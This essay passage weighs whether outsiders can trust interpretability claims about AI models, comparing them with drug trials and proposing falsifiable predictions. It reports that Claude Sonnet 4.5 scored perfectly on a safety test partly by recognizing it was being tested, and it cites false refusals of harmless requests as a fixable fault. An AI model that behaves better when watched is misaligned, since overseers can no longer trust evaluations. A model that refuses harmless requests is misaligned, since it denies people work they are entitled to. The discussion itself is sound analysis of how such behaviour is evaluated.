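Few applicants, managers or judges will ever check an interpretability result, but the results may still be useful to them. People board aircraft and take medicines without being able to check the engineering or the chemistry. They rely on signs they can judge, such as whether the testers were independent, whether other teams got the same result and whether anyone would have published bad news. Interpretability researchers sometimes publish bad news about their own company's products. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on a safety test depended partly on the model recognizing that it was being tested. An outsider who can't follow the method can still see that Anthropic had little to gain by inventing this.

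The comparison with medicine also supports the skeptics. Patients trust drugs mainly because trials have measured what happens to people who take them, and doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work. By that standard, the public should care more about how a model behaves in realistic use than about what researchers find inside it. Drug regulators also have agreed standards of evidence, while interpretability researchers still disagree about which units to study. Nobody knows how often their methods miss a dangerous mechanism, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Developers also usually decide which outsiders can examine their models, so their findings are hard to confirm independently.

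The skeptics seem right about broad reassurances. People who accept the claim "We have looked inside the model and it is safe" are trusting a method whose error rate nobody knows, and if the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, the claim could persuade people who have learned nothing from it. The skeptics' case is weaker against narrow claims that come with a prediction. A developer might announce that it has found the cause of false refusals, and that after the repair the model will refuse no more than 5 of 100 harmless requests chosen by an outside group. If the model then refused 40, people who couldn't read a single node of the graph would still understand that the prediction had failed.
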